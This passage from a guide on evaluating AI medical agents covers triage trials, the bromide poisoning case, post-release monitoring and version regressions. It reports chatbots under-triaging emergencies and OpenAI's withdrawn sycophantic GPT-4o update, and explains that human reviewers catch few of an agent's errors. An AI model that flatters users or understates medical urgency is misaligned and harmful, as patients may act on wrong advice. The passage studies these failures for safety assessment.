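Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

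The table shows two losses. With GPT-4o, the first loss, from 94.7% to 65.7%, occurred because people told the model less than the full scenario contained. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more later in only 7 of those. The second loss, from 65.7% to at most 34.5%, occurred between the chat and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. In the participants' final lists, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better, so people could not pick out the good suggestions.

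The models also made errors. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model in the role of the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. Tests with simulated patients can still reveal that a model fails to ask about medical history, but they can't supply the rates for a risk estimate.

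The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 to take part. People in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, and the models date from 2024. Newer models ask more questions and might narrow the gap, but developers who claim this should run the same kind of trial. The control group is the part of the design most worth copying, because a system should be compared with what patients would do without it.

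### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February. They wrote 60 cases and collected 960 replies by presenting each case under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms.

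The product recommended too little urgency for 52% of the emergencies. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke well, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the advice often shifted towards less urgent care when a relative made light of the symptoms.

OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. That objection is partly fair, because in a real conversation the agent can ask follow-up questions. The 52% is also an uncertain estimate, even for cases of this kind, because 960 replies to 60 cases give much less information than 960 separate cases would.

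But the objection doesn't make the result reassuring. The written cases gave the model clear clinical facts, and Bean and colleagues found that models did worse when real people had to supply the facts. Real use could be safer than the test because of follow-up questions, or more dangerous because of missing information. OpenAI is in the best position to find out, by having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations about urgent symptoms. The updates are a reason to repeat the test on the current version.

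### Confident wording and human reviewers

A wrong answer does more damage if people believe it. Two participants in the UK trial seemed to treat the model like a person when explaining their choices, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". A remark like this is only enough to suggest a question for an experiment.

In the closest experiment, from 2024, researchers at Princeton and Microsoft had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more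 accurate.

People also trust bad medical advice written in ordinary chatbot prose. In another 2025 experiment, 300 participants rated answers from doctors and from a language model. They found even the model's inaccurate answers trustworthy and said they would probably follow them. The study didn't vary the wording, so it cannot show that confident wording caused their trust.

These results make it likely that confident wording increases reliance on wrong advice. They come from people answering questions on a screen, so nobody knows how large the effect is for a worried patient at home. An assessor can measure the effect for a particular agent by showing users the same wrong reply with and without an expression of doubt, and asking what they would do next. Correct replies need the same comparison, because expressing doubt also does harm if it puts people off good advice.

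Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. In 2023, German researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The study used images rather than conversations, but a supervisor who reads a transcript next to the agent's own interpretation faces the same temptation to accept the system's answer.

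Such figures belong in the risk calculation. If supervisors review one call in five and notice 46% of the errors in those calls, they catch about 9% of all errors. A hospital can measure its own rate by planting known errors in the review queue, with safeguards so that no planted record affects a real patient. Supervisors might notice more errors if they recorded the symptoms from the transcript before seeing the agent's version, but this would slow the review.

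### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) describes a poisoning to which a chatbot may have contributed. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

He later explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks after discharge.

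The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what the man asked, what the reply said or whether it contained a warning. They inferred from the dates that the model was ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The man said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors say this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what reply he received, because replies vary from run to run and depend on earlier messages.

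The evidence in this case fits an omission at least as well as a hallucination, which is how the case is often described. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so the reply may have contained no false statement, and a checker that compared each claim with a chemistry reference might have passed it. When the doctors ran their own test, the reply did not ask about the purpose or warn against eating bromide.

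Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to the terms of service, which state that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The man was asking about his diet and probably did not think of that as treatment. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a person may act on information from a chatbot for months without telling a doctor, so the developer may never learn of the error.

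### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cover only the situations their designers imagined. Monitoring after release has to find the rest, and the rates it measures should replace the guesses in the risk calculation.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations gives an unbiased estimate of the rate of common faults but often misses rare ones. In the invented clinic, the agent misrecords flashes in 5 of 10,000 calls. A random sample of 500 calls has about a 23% chance of including any of them. Reviewers should therefore also read every transcript that mentions light, flashes or a shadow when the record shows no symptom. Keyword searches miss unusual wording, so reviewers still need the random sample.

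Some errors don't show up in the transcript, for example when the speech recogniser dropped the important word. To find these, the clinic can list the patients who came back with a detached retina within a few weeks and examine what the agent recorded when it called them.

A near miss is an error that somebody caught before it did harm. In the same example, people catch three missed reports of flashes a month, while a patient loses vision about once every five months, so there are about 15 near misses for each injury. Near misses give the clinic a chance to correct a fault before it injures someone, provided staff and patients can report them in a minute or two. A fall in the number of reports may mean that the agent has improved or that people have given up reporting, and the clinic can plant errors to help tell which.

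For each conversation, the clinic should log the same information it would need to replay a test run, especially the exact model version. It should also log the version of the document collection, any confidence scores, and what the supervisor saw and decided.

With such a record, the doctors in the bromide case could have read the reply instead of guessing its contents. The logs contain health data, so the clinic also needs a legal basis for keeping them, access controls and a deletion date.

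Before release, the clinic should also decide what will make it switch the agent off. For example, if it confirms that the agent missed an emergency, it could suspend the function that failed until it has found the cause. People find it harder to agree on such a rule once a service has become convenient.

### When the model changes

Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, warns that a new model version or a change of settings can break something that used to work, but relies on other researchers' work for this claim.

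More direct evidence comes from 2023, when researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51% at identifying prime numbers, and by about four percentage points on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Some other tasks improved, and the product name shown to users did not change. These versions are long obsolete, so the figures show that regressions happen, but not how common they are now.

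The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a more instructive example. According to the company, the update had done well in standard tests before release, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Rerunning a test suite protects only against the faults it covers, so developers should add a test case for every incident after release.

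The assessor has to rerun the whole suite after each change, including changes to instructions, documents or thresholds, and should compare the versions case by case. If the old version handles 920 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 935, the net gain of 15 may consist of 55 cases that only the new version gets right and 40 that only the old version got right. If 6 of those 40 are urgent referrals, the clinic should not release the update, whatever the average. The assessor needs to run each of the 40 several times, because some of the failures will be random variation.

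Retraining counts as a change too. Hinata's requirements include retraining on new patient conversations at least every quarter, or when accuracy in live use drops by more than 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 93% to 90%, reviewers would need to label roughly 600 messages, which would take a clinic a year at 50 messages a month.

Hospitals that buy access to a commercial model may not hear about every change to it. If the supplier offers a fixed, dated version, the hospital should use it and move to the next one only after testing. If not, the hospital can send the same few dozen test messages every day and investigate if the replies shift. It can also run a new version alongside the old one on incoming messages, without showing the new replies to patients, and have clinicians read the cases where the two disagree. The hospital should keep the old version available until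 that comparison is complete, so staff can switch back within minutes if patients start to receive worse advice.
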